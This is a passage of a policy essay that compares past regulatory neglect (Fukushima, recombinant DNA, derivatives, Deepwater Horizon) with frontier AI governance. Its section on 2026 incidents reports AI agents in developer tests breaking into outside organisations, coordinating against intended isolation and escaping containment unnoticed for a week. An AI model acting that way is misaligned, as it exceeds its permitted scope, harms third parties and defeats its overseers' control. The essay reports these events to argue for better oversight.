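Other companies on the same coast had similar information and drew different conclusions. At Onagawa, the plant closest to the earthquake, a committee of engineers estimated in 1968, from recent events, that the highest tsunami would be about 3 metres. They also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, although they did not know how high these had been locally, and the company set the site's elevation at 14.8 metres. In 2011 a wave of about 13 metres struck both Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi, and the reactors at Onagawa shut down safely. At Tokai, further south, the operator raised the tsunami height it planned for from 4.9 to 5.7 metres. It finished a 6.1-metre wall around its seawater pumps on 9 March 2011, two days before the water there reached 5.4 metres.

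These comparisons are stronger evidence than Fukushima alone because they include plants that avoided disaster. They suggest that a record of past tsunamis can help people make good decisions but does not guarantee them. Luck also played a part. The land at Onagawa sank by a metre in the earthquake, which nearly used up the plant's margin, and Tokai's pumps might have been exposed if the work there had finished later.

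Japanese courts have disagreed about whether anyone should be held responsible. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled, with one judge dissenting, that the state did not have to compensate evacuees. The majority accepted that the 2008 estimate was a reasonable worst case, but was not persuaded that acting on it would have prevented the accident. NISA would probably have ordered a sea wall, and the actual wave was much bigger than the estimate. The wave left water up to 5.5 metres deep near the main buildings and also came over the east side of the site, where the estimate had shown no flooding.

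A month later the Tokyo District Court ordered former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen, finding that the 2002 assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" (The Asahi Shimbun, *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, 2022). The Tokyo High Court overturned that order in 2025, ruling that the executives could not have foreseen such a tsunami (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*). The Supreme Court had used similar reasoning that March when it finalised the criminal acquittals of Muto and another executive.

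The case for neglect is strong despite these rulings. TEPCO had an official warning and its own calculation that a tsunami could flood the site, and nearly three years later it had built no defence against such a wave. The courts decided whether people were guilty and whether an order would have worked, so they did not have to decide whether officials gave the danger the attention it deserved. The rulings are still a reason to be wary of hindsight, since the 2011 earthquake was the largest ever recorded in Japan and nobody at TEPCO had predicted its size.

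In its reasoning about the sea wall, the Supreme Court also assumed that the only remedy was to keep the water out. Synolakis and Kânoğlu think the low position of the generators doomed the plant, and some generators at higher or drier points would have helped against a wave of any size. NAIIC thought the accident might have been preventable if Japan had copied measures that American regulators ordered after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to help plants cope with large fires and explosions. The Americans had terrorists in mind, but a plant that can cool its reactors without its normal power supply is safer whatever cuts the supply. Such preparations are especially useful against new hazards because they do not depend on predicting the cause.

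### Recombinant DNA: action without an accident

In the early years of genetic engineering, scientists acted quickly on a danger that was only theoretical. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and spread. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer demonstrated a simple way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Any competent laboratory could then make this combined DNA, called recombinant DNA.

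At a scientific conference in June 1973, participants decided to write to the US National Academy of Sciences about the possible dangers. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would have inserted DNA from animal viruses. No accident had happened, and the signatories admitted that their concern rested on judgments about potential risks, with little experimental evidence. Laboratories around the world generally complied with the request.

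About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. For the riskier experiments they wanted both secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and they ruled out a few experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on these ideas. It relaxed them over the following years as evidence grew that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared.

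Critics point out that the scientists were writing rules for their own work, partly to keep legislators from writing them. The organisers also left biological warfare off the agenda, although it is now among the main worries about the technology. The feared accidents never happened, so nobody can show that the precautions prevented one. But the scientists gave the danger a great deal of attention, considering that the evidence for it in 1974 was little more than a plausible mechanism. The pause delayed certain experiments by only a few months.

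Several conditions made this possible:

- Few laboratories were doing the work, and the leading scientists knew one another, so a letter in a journal could reach nearly everyone who mattered.
- Public money paid for most of the research, which gave the NIH a way to enforce its guidelines without a new law.
- Companies had little at stake. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first major company in the field, only in April 1976.
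- The precautions were familiar, since microbiologists had long handled dangerous germs in sealed laboratories.
- The scientists and their staff would probably have been the first people infected.

Public money mattered most for enforcement, because the 1976 guidelines did not bind private companies, which could only promise to follow them. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists in the 1970s could speak freely because most worked in public institutions, and that this changed once many worked for companies.

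### What AI has and lacks

Frontier AI meets the first of these conditions in part. A small number of companies train the most capable models, but they compete fiercely and work in rival countries. Vermeer found that technologies also differ in whether they can foster a community of shared interests for governance. The molecular biologists of 1974 had such a community because they published their methods and shared a funder.

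Private investors pay for most frontier AI work, so no agency can stop a company's work by withdrawing a grant. Carpenter and colleagues describe hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Berg's laboratory gave up a few experiments when it paused, but an AI company that paused could lose its lead, and the people who bear the risk are mostly outside the company.

AI researchers have tried to follow the example. In January 2017 they met at Asilomar and agreed on 23 principles, which no funder could enforce. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months, and no leading company agreed. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, but only after its agents had attacked outside systems, whereas the 1974 pause covered a whole field and came before any accident.

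The response to recombinant DNA is evidence that people can act on a new hazard, but it gives little reason to expect the AI industry to do so voluntarily. The NIH had power over laboratories because it gave them public funding. AI would need some other means of enforcement, such as a law.

### Sorting the feared harms

Most catastrophes that people fear from AI are old dangers with a new cause. The table sorts the main ones into the three grades.

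| Feared harm | Grade | What has already happened | What AI might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on essential services | Old danger, new cause | Hackers have cut off electricity and disrupted hospitals | Agents that carry out attacks themselves, quickly and in large numbers |
| Biological attack | Old danger, new cause | States have built biological weapons, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001 | Expert help for people who could not otherwise make a weapon |
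| Financial crash | Old danger, new cause | Automated trading has already caused market turmoil | Many firms relying on the same few models |
| AI system that people cannot stop | Known in theory | No event | The hazard itself |
| Harms that nobody has described | Unknown in kind | Nothing that anyone could recognise | Unknown |

The lesson from past neglect applies with little change to recognised hazards. Governments have agencies for public health, computer security and financial stability. These agencies have records of earlier attacks and crises, but not of ones caused by AI. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams playing terrorists planned biological attacks, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. The models tested were far weaker than today's, so an agency that still relied on the result would be repeating the error of using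 an old calculation after conditions had changed.

Loss of control over an AI system is the strongest case for the objection. Regulators have no catalogue of past events from which to estimate how often such systems escape their operators, so the advice to study the record is of limited use. The mechanisms behind neglect still operate, though, and the lack of precedent probably strengthens them. No official can recall an example, and a company that wants to postpone safety work can ask for more research with better justification than TEPCO had.

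When a kind of danger is unknown, a regulator has no evidence to neglect, but it can still fail to look for evidence. Kolt argues that AI's large risks are hard to predict because progress is hard to predict, and that capabilities can appear without warning as models grow. If so, the last row of the table may matter more for AI than for reactors, and regulators have more reason to search for new hazards and to prepare in ways that do not depend on the cause.

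### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that a group of its own agents had probably carried it out between 11 and 13 July. The agents were in an internal OpenAI test of their ability to exploit security weaknesses, and one of the models was unreleased, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

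METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave further details that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Its researchers reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

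At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, AP reported that OpenAI agents had probed US government websites.

Before 2026, it was reasonable to regard it as speculative that an AI agent would attack an outside organisation without being instructed to. This has now happened at two companies. The same is true of large numbers of agents cooperating in ways that their developer had not authorised. Both happened during testing, but many proposed safeguards apply only when a company releases a model. The bill that American legislators introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not cover a breach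 like the one that prompted it.

The Asilomar scientists relied on containment for recombinant DNA research. The nearest equivalent in AI is an isolated computing environment where developers test dangerous capabilities, and this containment failed repeatedly in 2026. The incidents were failures of known precautions, more like laboratory escapes than unforeseeable events.

Permanent loss of human control over an AI system remains theoretical. OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it had identified them, and nothing in METR's account of their motives suggests that they were trying to escape human control for good. But OpenAI did not identify them until a week after the attack ended. A weaker form of lost control has now occurred, in which a developer can stop a system but does not notice in time that it needs to.

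Officials can learn almost nothing about biological weapons from the break-ins, which were also far smaller than an attack that shut down a power grid. Regulators now risk judging what AI can do by these incidents and preparing for another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. TEPCO made that mistake with earthquakes of magnitude 7.5.

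## The speed of the technology and the speed of rule-making

If an official spends a year studying the agents that broke into Hugging Face, most customers will have replaced the models involved by the time the study is finished. Critics of the nuclear comparison often cite this problem. They argue that regulators of reactors and oil rigs at least had time to learn, and that AI moves too fast for their history to be of much use. But speed can mean how quickly the technology changes, how quickly an accident unfolds or how quickly officials write rules.

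### Three speeds

Frontier AI changes much faster than nuclear technology. A nuclear plant may run for 40 years or more on much the same core design, so an inspector's findings from ten years ago mostly still apply. Test results for an AI model are of little use in judging the model that replaces it a few months later.

An accident can go from first fault to serious damage quickly even where the technology barely changes. The main tsunami reached Fukushima Daiichi about 50 minutes after the earthquake, and fuel in Unit 1 was melting within hours. Software can fail even faster. On 1 August 2012 faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, sent out millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $400 million. No regulator could have intervened usefully in either case, so protection had to be in place already.

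Regulators also learn at very different speeds. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Five weeks later, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved automatic trading pauses for individual shares. It had clear authority over the exchanges, which already knew how to halt trading. In other cases, regulators have taken more than a decade to respond.

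Neglect depends mainly on how fast capabilities grow compared with how fast regulators learn. When capabilities grow quickly, evidence about AI goes out of date sooner, much as the flood calculations in the invented dam example went out of date when the forest was cleared. How fast an accident unfolds affects the remedy more than the neglect, because it determines how much a regulator must decide in advance.

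### The Collingridge dilemma

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls frontier AI a classic case of a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that a British Royal Commission on motor cars in the 1900s thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. Traffic deaths later became the greater problem, when whole towns relied on cars.

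Legal scholars also write about a "pacing problem", meaning that law changes more slowly than technology. This problem overlaps with Collingridge's dilemma but needs a different remedy. Faster procedures help with pacing, but a parliament that could pass a law overnight would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it would not know what to put in the law. Collingridge's own answer was to favour decisions that are easy to reverse and to keep looking for signs that they were wrong.

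AI policy has both problems. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the New York Times interviewed more than 20 lawmakers, technologists and policy experts and concluded that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between technology and policymaking. The technology also shows signs of becoming hard to change. AP reports that President Trump resists anything that could hinder the industry, partly because he sees it as an engine of the American stock market.

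### Derivatives before 2008

Finance is a good test of whether AI's speed sets it apart, because one financial market outgrew its regulators long before modern AI. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. Traders buy some derivatives on exchanges, which publish prices and require deposits against losses. Banks and their clients privately negotiate others, called over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives.

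In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, published a paper that asked whether over-the-counter derivatives needed closer regulation but proposed no rules. The same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt issued a joint statement expressing "grave concerns". American law then banned most futures trading outside exchanges, and the three officials feared that the CFTC's questions would lead people to doubt whether existing contracts were legal. The problem was real, but Congress could have declared the contracts valid and still let an agency oversee the market.

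In September 1998, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund holding derivatives with a notional value of more than $1 trillion, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve arranged for 14 banks and securities firms to rescue it with $3.6 billion of their own money. In October, Congress barred the CFTC from writing new rules on OTC derivatives for about six months. Brooksley Born, who had led the CFTC's effort to regulate them, left the agency in 1999. In December 2000, the Commodity Futures Modernization Act exempted most OTC derivatives from regulation by the CFTC and the SEC.

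The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) usually measures the size of the market by its notional amount, the sum on which the two sides calculate what they owe each other. This was $72 trillion in June 1998, $95 trillion at the end of 2000 and $673 trillion in June 2008. From the end of 2000 to June 2008, it doubled about every 2.7 years. Credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower fails to repay, grew much faster, from $6.4 trillion at the end of 2004 to $58 trillion at the end of 2007, doubling about every 11 months.

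Notional amounts overstate what people could lose, since many contracts cancel each other out and a swap on $100 million may be worth very little. The BIS also estimates gross market value, roughly what it would cost to replace every contract at current prices. This rose from $3.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $20.3 trillion in June 2008, doubling almost as quickly as the notional amount.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to explain the 2008 crisis, split six to four in January 2011. The majority called the 2000 law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". Their main example was the insurer AIG, which sold credit default swaps on mortgage securities without setting aside enough money to cover them. The government eventually committed more than $180 billion to AIG.

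Three of the dissenters, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble and pointed out that banks had also failed in European countries with different rules. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed American housing policy. Some evidence supports the dissenters. When traders settled the swaps on Lehman Brothers in October 2008, net payments came to only about $5 billion.

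The dissents give good reason to doubt that regulating derivatives would have prevented the crisis. But the market's rapid growth does not explain why nobody regulated it. The CFTC asked its question when the market was about a ninth of its peak size, and Congress stopped it from acting on the answers. Some of this was a deliberate acceptance of risk, since officials gave reasons and published a report in 1999. The neglect came later, because the law required no review as the market grew and agencies had little power to find out who owed what to whom. As a result, a judgment about a $95 trillion market still applied when the market was seven times larger.

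### How fast AI is moving

The best-known measure of how fast AI is advancing comes from METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face agents. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on many of the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is predicted to complete on half its attempts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended.

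METR (2026) revised its estimates in January and found that the doubling time depends on the starting year. The table shows METR's figures beside those for derivatives.

| What grew | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| OTC derivatives, notional amount | End of 2000 to June 2008 | 32 months |
| OTC derivatives, gross market value | End of 2000 to June 2008 | 34 months |
| Credit default swaps, notional amount | End of 2004 to end of 2007 | 11 months |
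| AI task length | Since 2019 | 6.5 months |
| AI task length | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| AI task length | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |

The length of tasks AI can complete has grown faster than any of the derivatives figures. But a market that took 32 months to double still grew too fast for its regulators, so old judgments about a technology can become dangerous even when it advances more slowly than AI.

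METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. It now warns that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, because its suite contains too few long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times never changed the doubling time by more than 10 per cent. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

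Some doublings of AI time horizons are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Performance on real work is also lower than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success on the company's own research tasks rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do at work and how fast it is improving. He is right about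 the level, since a rough curve through OpenAI's four numbers puts the 50 per cent horizon at about two hours in October, far below the horizons METR had measured months earlier. The same curve gives about 50 minutes in March, which implies a doubling roughly every five months. This estimate rests on very little data, and Naam's claim about slow growth concerns tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, but the estimate does not suggest that progress on real work is slow.

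In November METR added harder and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Models still lag on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

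AI progress may be accelerating. After examining Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times for this estimate and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

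### From proposal to enforcement in Europe

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the Act became law in 2024. Duties for providers of these models applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission could fine providers from 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

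The power to fine came 1,929 days after the proposal. The number of doublings in that time depends on which METR trend one uses.

| Assumed doubling time | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days throughout | 9.8 | About 900-fold |
| 196.5 days to the end of 2022, then 131 days | 13.2 | About 9,000-fold |
| 196.5 days to the end of 2023, then 89 days | 15.7 | About 50,000-fold |

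Measurements of actual models fit the middle row best. GPT-3, the leading public model in April 2021, had a horizon of about 9 seconds. By the spring of 2026, METR estimated the horizon of the best model it had tested at 16 hours or more, an increase of at least 12.6 doublings. If Fithian is right, the four or so doublings between 2 and 30 minutes needed relatively little progress.

Legislators could have moved faster, but that alone would not have closed the gap. Even if a law had taken only one year from proposal to enforcement, there would have been two to four doublings in that time. Legislators also chose part of the delay to give companies and national authorities time to prepare. The authorities and the technical standards for high-risk systems were still late, and legislators postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

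### Why doubled task length is not doubled risk

Suppose a skilled person needs 40 hours to break into a company's network, and a model with a time horizon of *h* hours succeeds with probability *h* / (*h* + 40). This formula is a simple version of the kind of curve METR fits to its data.

| Horizon | Chance that one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 hours | 11% |
| 10 hours | 20% |
| 20 hours | 33% |
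| 40 hours | 50% |
| 80 hours | 67% |
| 160 hours | 80% |

The last two doublings together add less than one doubling's worth of danger. Attackers who can retry unnoticed do not need as long a horizon. With a horizon of 5 hours, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 69 per cent of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model that fails a task often fails it every time. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

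The harm also depends on steps that the model cannot perform. If a biological attack needed laboratory work that succeeds one time in a hundred, the whole plan would succeed at most 1 per cent of the time, however good the model's advice. Defenders may use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. But risk could grow faster than task length, because a model that can finish an attack without an expert's help makes that attack possible for many more people.

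A regulator therefore can't work out the danger from METR's chart, just as nobody could work out the losses of 2008 from the notional amount of derivatives. Rapid growth in either measure is a reason to check whether earlier conclusions about the risk still hold.

### Britain's red flags

People who want governments to wait have a historical example in Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 article in the Washington University Law Review, shows that the danger was real. Steam traction engines could weigh 12 to 14 tons, they frightened horses in narrow lanes, and members of Parliament mentioned fatal accidents. Railway companies and operators of horse-drawn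 carriages also lobbied for the Act, since road vehicles competed with them.

By the 1890s engineers were building petrol cars that weighed about a ton, and the law still treated them as locomotives. Parliament loosened the rules in 1878 but did not repeal the flag requirement and raise the limit to 14 miles an hour until 1896. Critics have long claimed that Britain lost its early lead in making cars because of the Act. The article reports this claim but does not prove it. Karl Benz built his first car only in the mid-1880s, so for about two-thirds of its 31 years the Act applied mainly to the heavy machines Parliament had in mind. The damage probably came in the last decade, when Parliament was slow to notice that the vehicles had changed.

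Parliament regulated too much with the Red Flag Act and Congress too little with the derivatives law, but both fixed a judgment about an early form of a technology or market and kept it after the thing had changed. That is a reason to review decisions often, whether they impose rules or rule them out. The Red Flag Act also counts against the common advice to write strict and specific rules as soon as a danger appears, because specific rules go out of date quickly when a technology changes quickly.

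Rules that define frontier AI by computing power can become outdated as computing gets cheaper. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the law review article, policy analysts projected that the cost of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate of decline, it would have dropped below $100 million in about a year and a half. Under the final bill, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold starting in 2027, but it could not have lowered the cost threshold.

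The threshold could also miss capable models. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used an estimated 3 per cent of the bill's computing threshold, yet it outscored frontier models from a few months earlier on one benchmark. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why this could become common. The thresholds assume that capability comes mainly from larger training runs, but companies have increasingly improved their models by letting them reason for longer when they answer. The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations creates only a presumption, and the Commission can designate other models, but Caputo expects the number to matter more in practice than the wording suggests. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold may also catch more and more models that nobody considers dangerous.

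### Rules that age more slowly

One response to the pacing problem is to regulate how a company manages danger rather than how it designs its product. After the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to write a "safety case" explaining what could go wrong on each installation and how they would control it. The regulator must accept each safety case. Such a rule still works when the technology changes, because the operator must revise its safety case when the installation changes. The EU AI Act similarly requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

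The weakness of process rules is that the company does most of the analysis and can put it off, as TEPCO did with its tsunami check when the regulator let it. Critics of Senate Bill 1047 raised a similar worry about developers assessing their own models. Process rules can keep up with fast-changing technology only if someone outside the company checks its analysis and can reject it.

The harm from slow regulation also depends on whether a product can be sold while it is being checked. Under the 1906 American food and drug law, as the Supreme Court read it in 1914, the government had to prove that an added ingredient could make a food harmful, so the product stayed on sale during a slow investigation. Since 1938, makers of new drugs have had to show that they are safe before selling them. This makes a slow regulator much less dangerous, but it also delays useful products. Senate Bill 1047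 required a risk assessment before release but did not make release depend on government approval.

Another response is to agree in advance on what will trigger action. American stock exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts after the 1987 crash. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, which happened on four days in March 2020. Nobody had to meet or gather support while prices were falling. The trigger works because it measures the harm directly and everyone can see the index.

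AI has no equally good gauge. Computing power is easy to count but only loosely connected to danger. Tests of dangerous capabilities are more closely connected to it, but a model can exceed the range they measure. If a law had required extra safeguards once a model's time horizon passed 40 hours, METR's suite in the spring of 2026 could not have shown whether a model had done so. Such a law would need a default for models that exceed the test's range, and the cautious default is to treat them as having passed the threshold.

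Trout proposes a third approach, in which the government requires AI developers to buy insurance against catastrophic harm and insurers adjust their prices as they learn. Insurers can change premiums every year without a vote. Trout acknowledges that insurers sometimes underprice risk to win business. AIG sold what amounted to insurance on mortgage securities, misjudged the risk, and lost more money than almost any other company.

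### Near misses and learning

Speed could help regulators in one respect, because a technology that spreads quickly also produces near misses quickly. The 400 nuclear plants in the earlier example would have a severe accident about once every 25 years, but people run enormous numbers of AI agents every day. Parekh writes that by September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody had asked for.

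How much regulators learn depends on how many incidents they see before the technology changes. Suppose a regulator needs 30 comparable incidents to estimate how often a safeguard fails. If companies report 60 a year, collecting them takes six months, during which the length of tasks AI can complete grows 2.6-fold on METR's trend since 2023. If companies report 600 a year, it takes 18 days, and task length grows by about 10 per cent. Prompt and complete reporting can therefore offset much of the technology's speed, as long as the incidents are similar enough to count together.

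Regulators do not yet routinely receive reports like these. AP lists mandatory incident reporting among the leading proposals still under discussion in Congress. In Europe, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But the Act largely exempts research and testing before release, so it was unclear whether it covered the Hugging Face break-in.

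Officials can also draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss. Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed while Congress was arguing about whether anyone should oversee OTC derivatives. The Federal Reserve had to organise the rescue, which suggested that one firm's trades could endanger many others. But private firms supplied all the money, so opponents of regulation could also take the episode as evidence that firms can handle such crises themselves.

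## Regulators that failed and regulators that do not exist

Governments learn little from near misses unless some agency has the job of studying them and the power to act on what it finds. Japan had such an agency before Fukushima, and it let TEPCO postpone its tsunami check. The United States has no such agency for frontier AI, so a sceptic can argue that lessons from failed regulators do not apply there. Two American cases help test this argument. Offshore drilling had a regulator that failed, while steamboats carried passengers for decades before Congress required boiler inspections.

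### The agency behind Deepwater Horizon

In 2010 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, oversaw oil and gas production in federal waters. Its leases accounted for about 27 per cent of the country's oil and 15 per cent of its natural gas (Institute for Environmental Diplomacy & Security, 2021). MMS managed the leases, collected the revenue, issued drilling permits, inspected the rigs and enforced the safety rules. This gave it a dual mandate to promote the industry and keep it safe. Graham and Reilly, who led the national commission that President Obama appointed to investigate the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, concluded in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (2011) that political demand for revenue and industry pressure for quick permits had often pushed MMS to put those goals ahead of safety.

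Deepwater Horizon was a rig drilling an exploratory well, Macondo, for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010 its crew was preparing to leave the well until BP was ready to produce oil from it. They had pumped cement into the bottom to seal it and checked the seal with a negative-pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas pushes in. The test showed that the cement had failed, but the crew read it as a success. They then removed heavy drilling mud that would have helped hold the oil and gas down. The well erupted, and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to close a well in an emergency, did not shut it off. Eleven workers died and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. The commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, the cement contractor Halliburton and the rig's owner, Transocean.

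The regulator had left these steps largely to the companies. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission, 2011) reported that federal rules contained nothing meaningful on cementing a well and nothing at all on negative-pressure tests. The Interior Department had long adopted the technical standards of the American Petroleum Institute (API) as its own regulations. API is also the industry's main lobbyist, and people in the industry told the commission that its safety standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. For years API resisted an MMS plan to make every company show that it had a complete system for managing safety. Britain had required this since the aftermath of Piper Alpha, but the Interior Department did not announce such a requirement until September 2010.

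MMS neglected the danger of blowouts despite having evidence of it. In 2007 three of its staff reported that cementing problems had played a part in 18 of the 39 blowouts in waters it regulated between 1992 and 2006, yet the agency had no meaningful rules on cementing. The commission counted 79 accidents in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009 in which operators lost control of a well.

The usual safety statistics hid the problem. BP reported in 2009 that it had cut injuries and spills by about 75 per cent in ten years, and its recent record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent. But these figures mostly count everyday mishaps. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, investigators found that its managers measured and rewarded preventing personal injuries but neglected the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions.

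### Inspectors in the Gulf and the Pacific

The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* (2010) describes how MMS inspected offshore facilities and includes figures that allow a comparison of two MMS regions.

| | Gulf of Mexico | Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 55 | 5 |
| Facilities, not counting drilling rigs | About 3,100 | 23 |
| Facilities per inspector | About 56 | About 5 |
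| Share of inspections without warning, 2009 | Under 3% | 92% |

The Gulf would have needed about 670 inspectors to match the Pacific's ratio. Security rules and the requirement that helicopter pilots call before landing explain part of the difference in surprise visits. Some operators used the warning to stop work until the inspector had left.

Many inspectors believed their managers cared more about the number of inspections than their quality, which is close to what happened in the invented dam inspectorate. MMS also saved time by visiting some platforms it considered low-risk every other year, although the law required annual visits. It judged risk mainly by output, but a platform that produces little oil can still be old and badly maintained. It planned to rely on the operators' own inspections in the years between visits, but did not require them to submit the results.

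Permit staff were also under pressure. In the New Orleans district, applications to modify wells rose by 71 per cent between 2005 and 2009, and by 2010 ten more arrived each week than the staff could process. Since 2005 a fifth of the drilling permits in the Gulf had included at least one exemption from the regulations. Some exemptions let operators test the blind shear rams, the part of a blowout preventer that cuts the pipe and seals the well, every 14 days instead of every seven. Operators sometimes applied without giving the required justification. Some who could not get after-hours approval from one district's engineer telephoned another district.

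The inspector general's team, which did its fieldwork after the blowout and was looking for deficiencies, found no evidence that the heavy workload had led staff to approve applications improperly. More inspectors would probably not have prevented the Macondo blowout, because an inspector watching the negative-pressure test would have had no rule to enforce. The accident owed more to missing rules than to understaffing, though a better-staffed agency might have noticed the gap sooner.

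### How much the dual mandate explains

A month after the blowout, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered MMS to be split up because of its "three distinct and conflicting missions" (Interior Department, *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions*, 2010). The Regulatory Review, a publication on regulation, asked whether the spill would have been less likely if MMS had not also collected revenue from the companies it oversaw.

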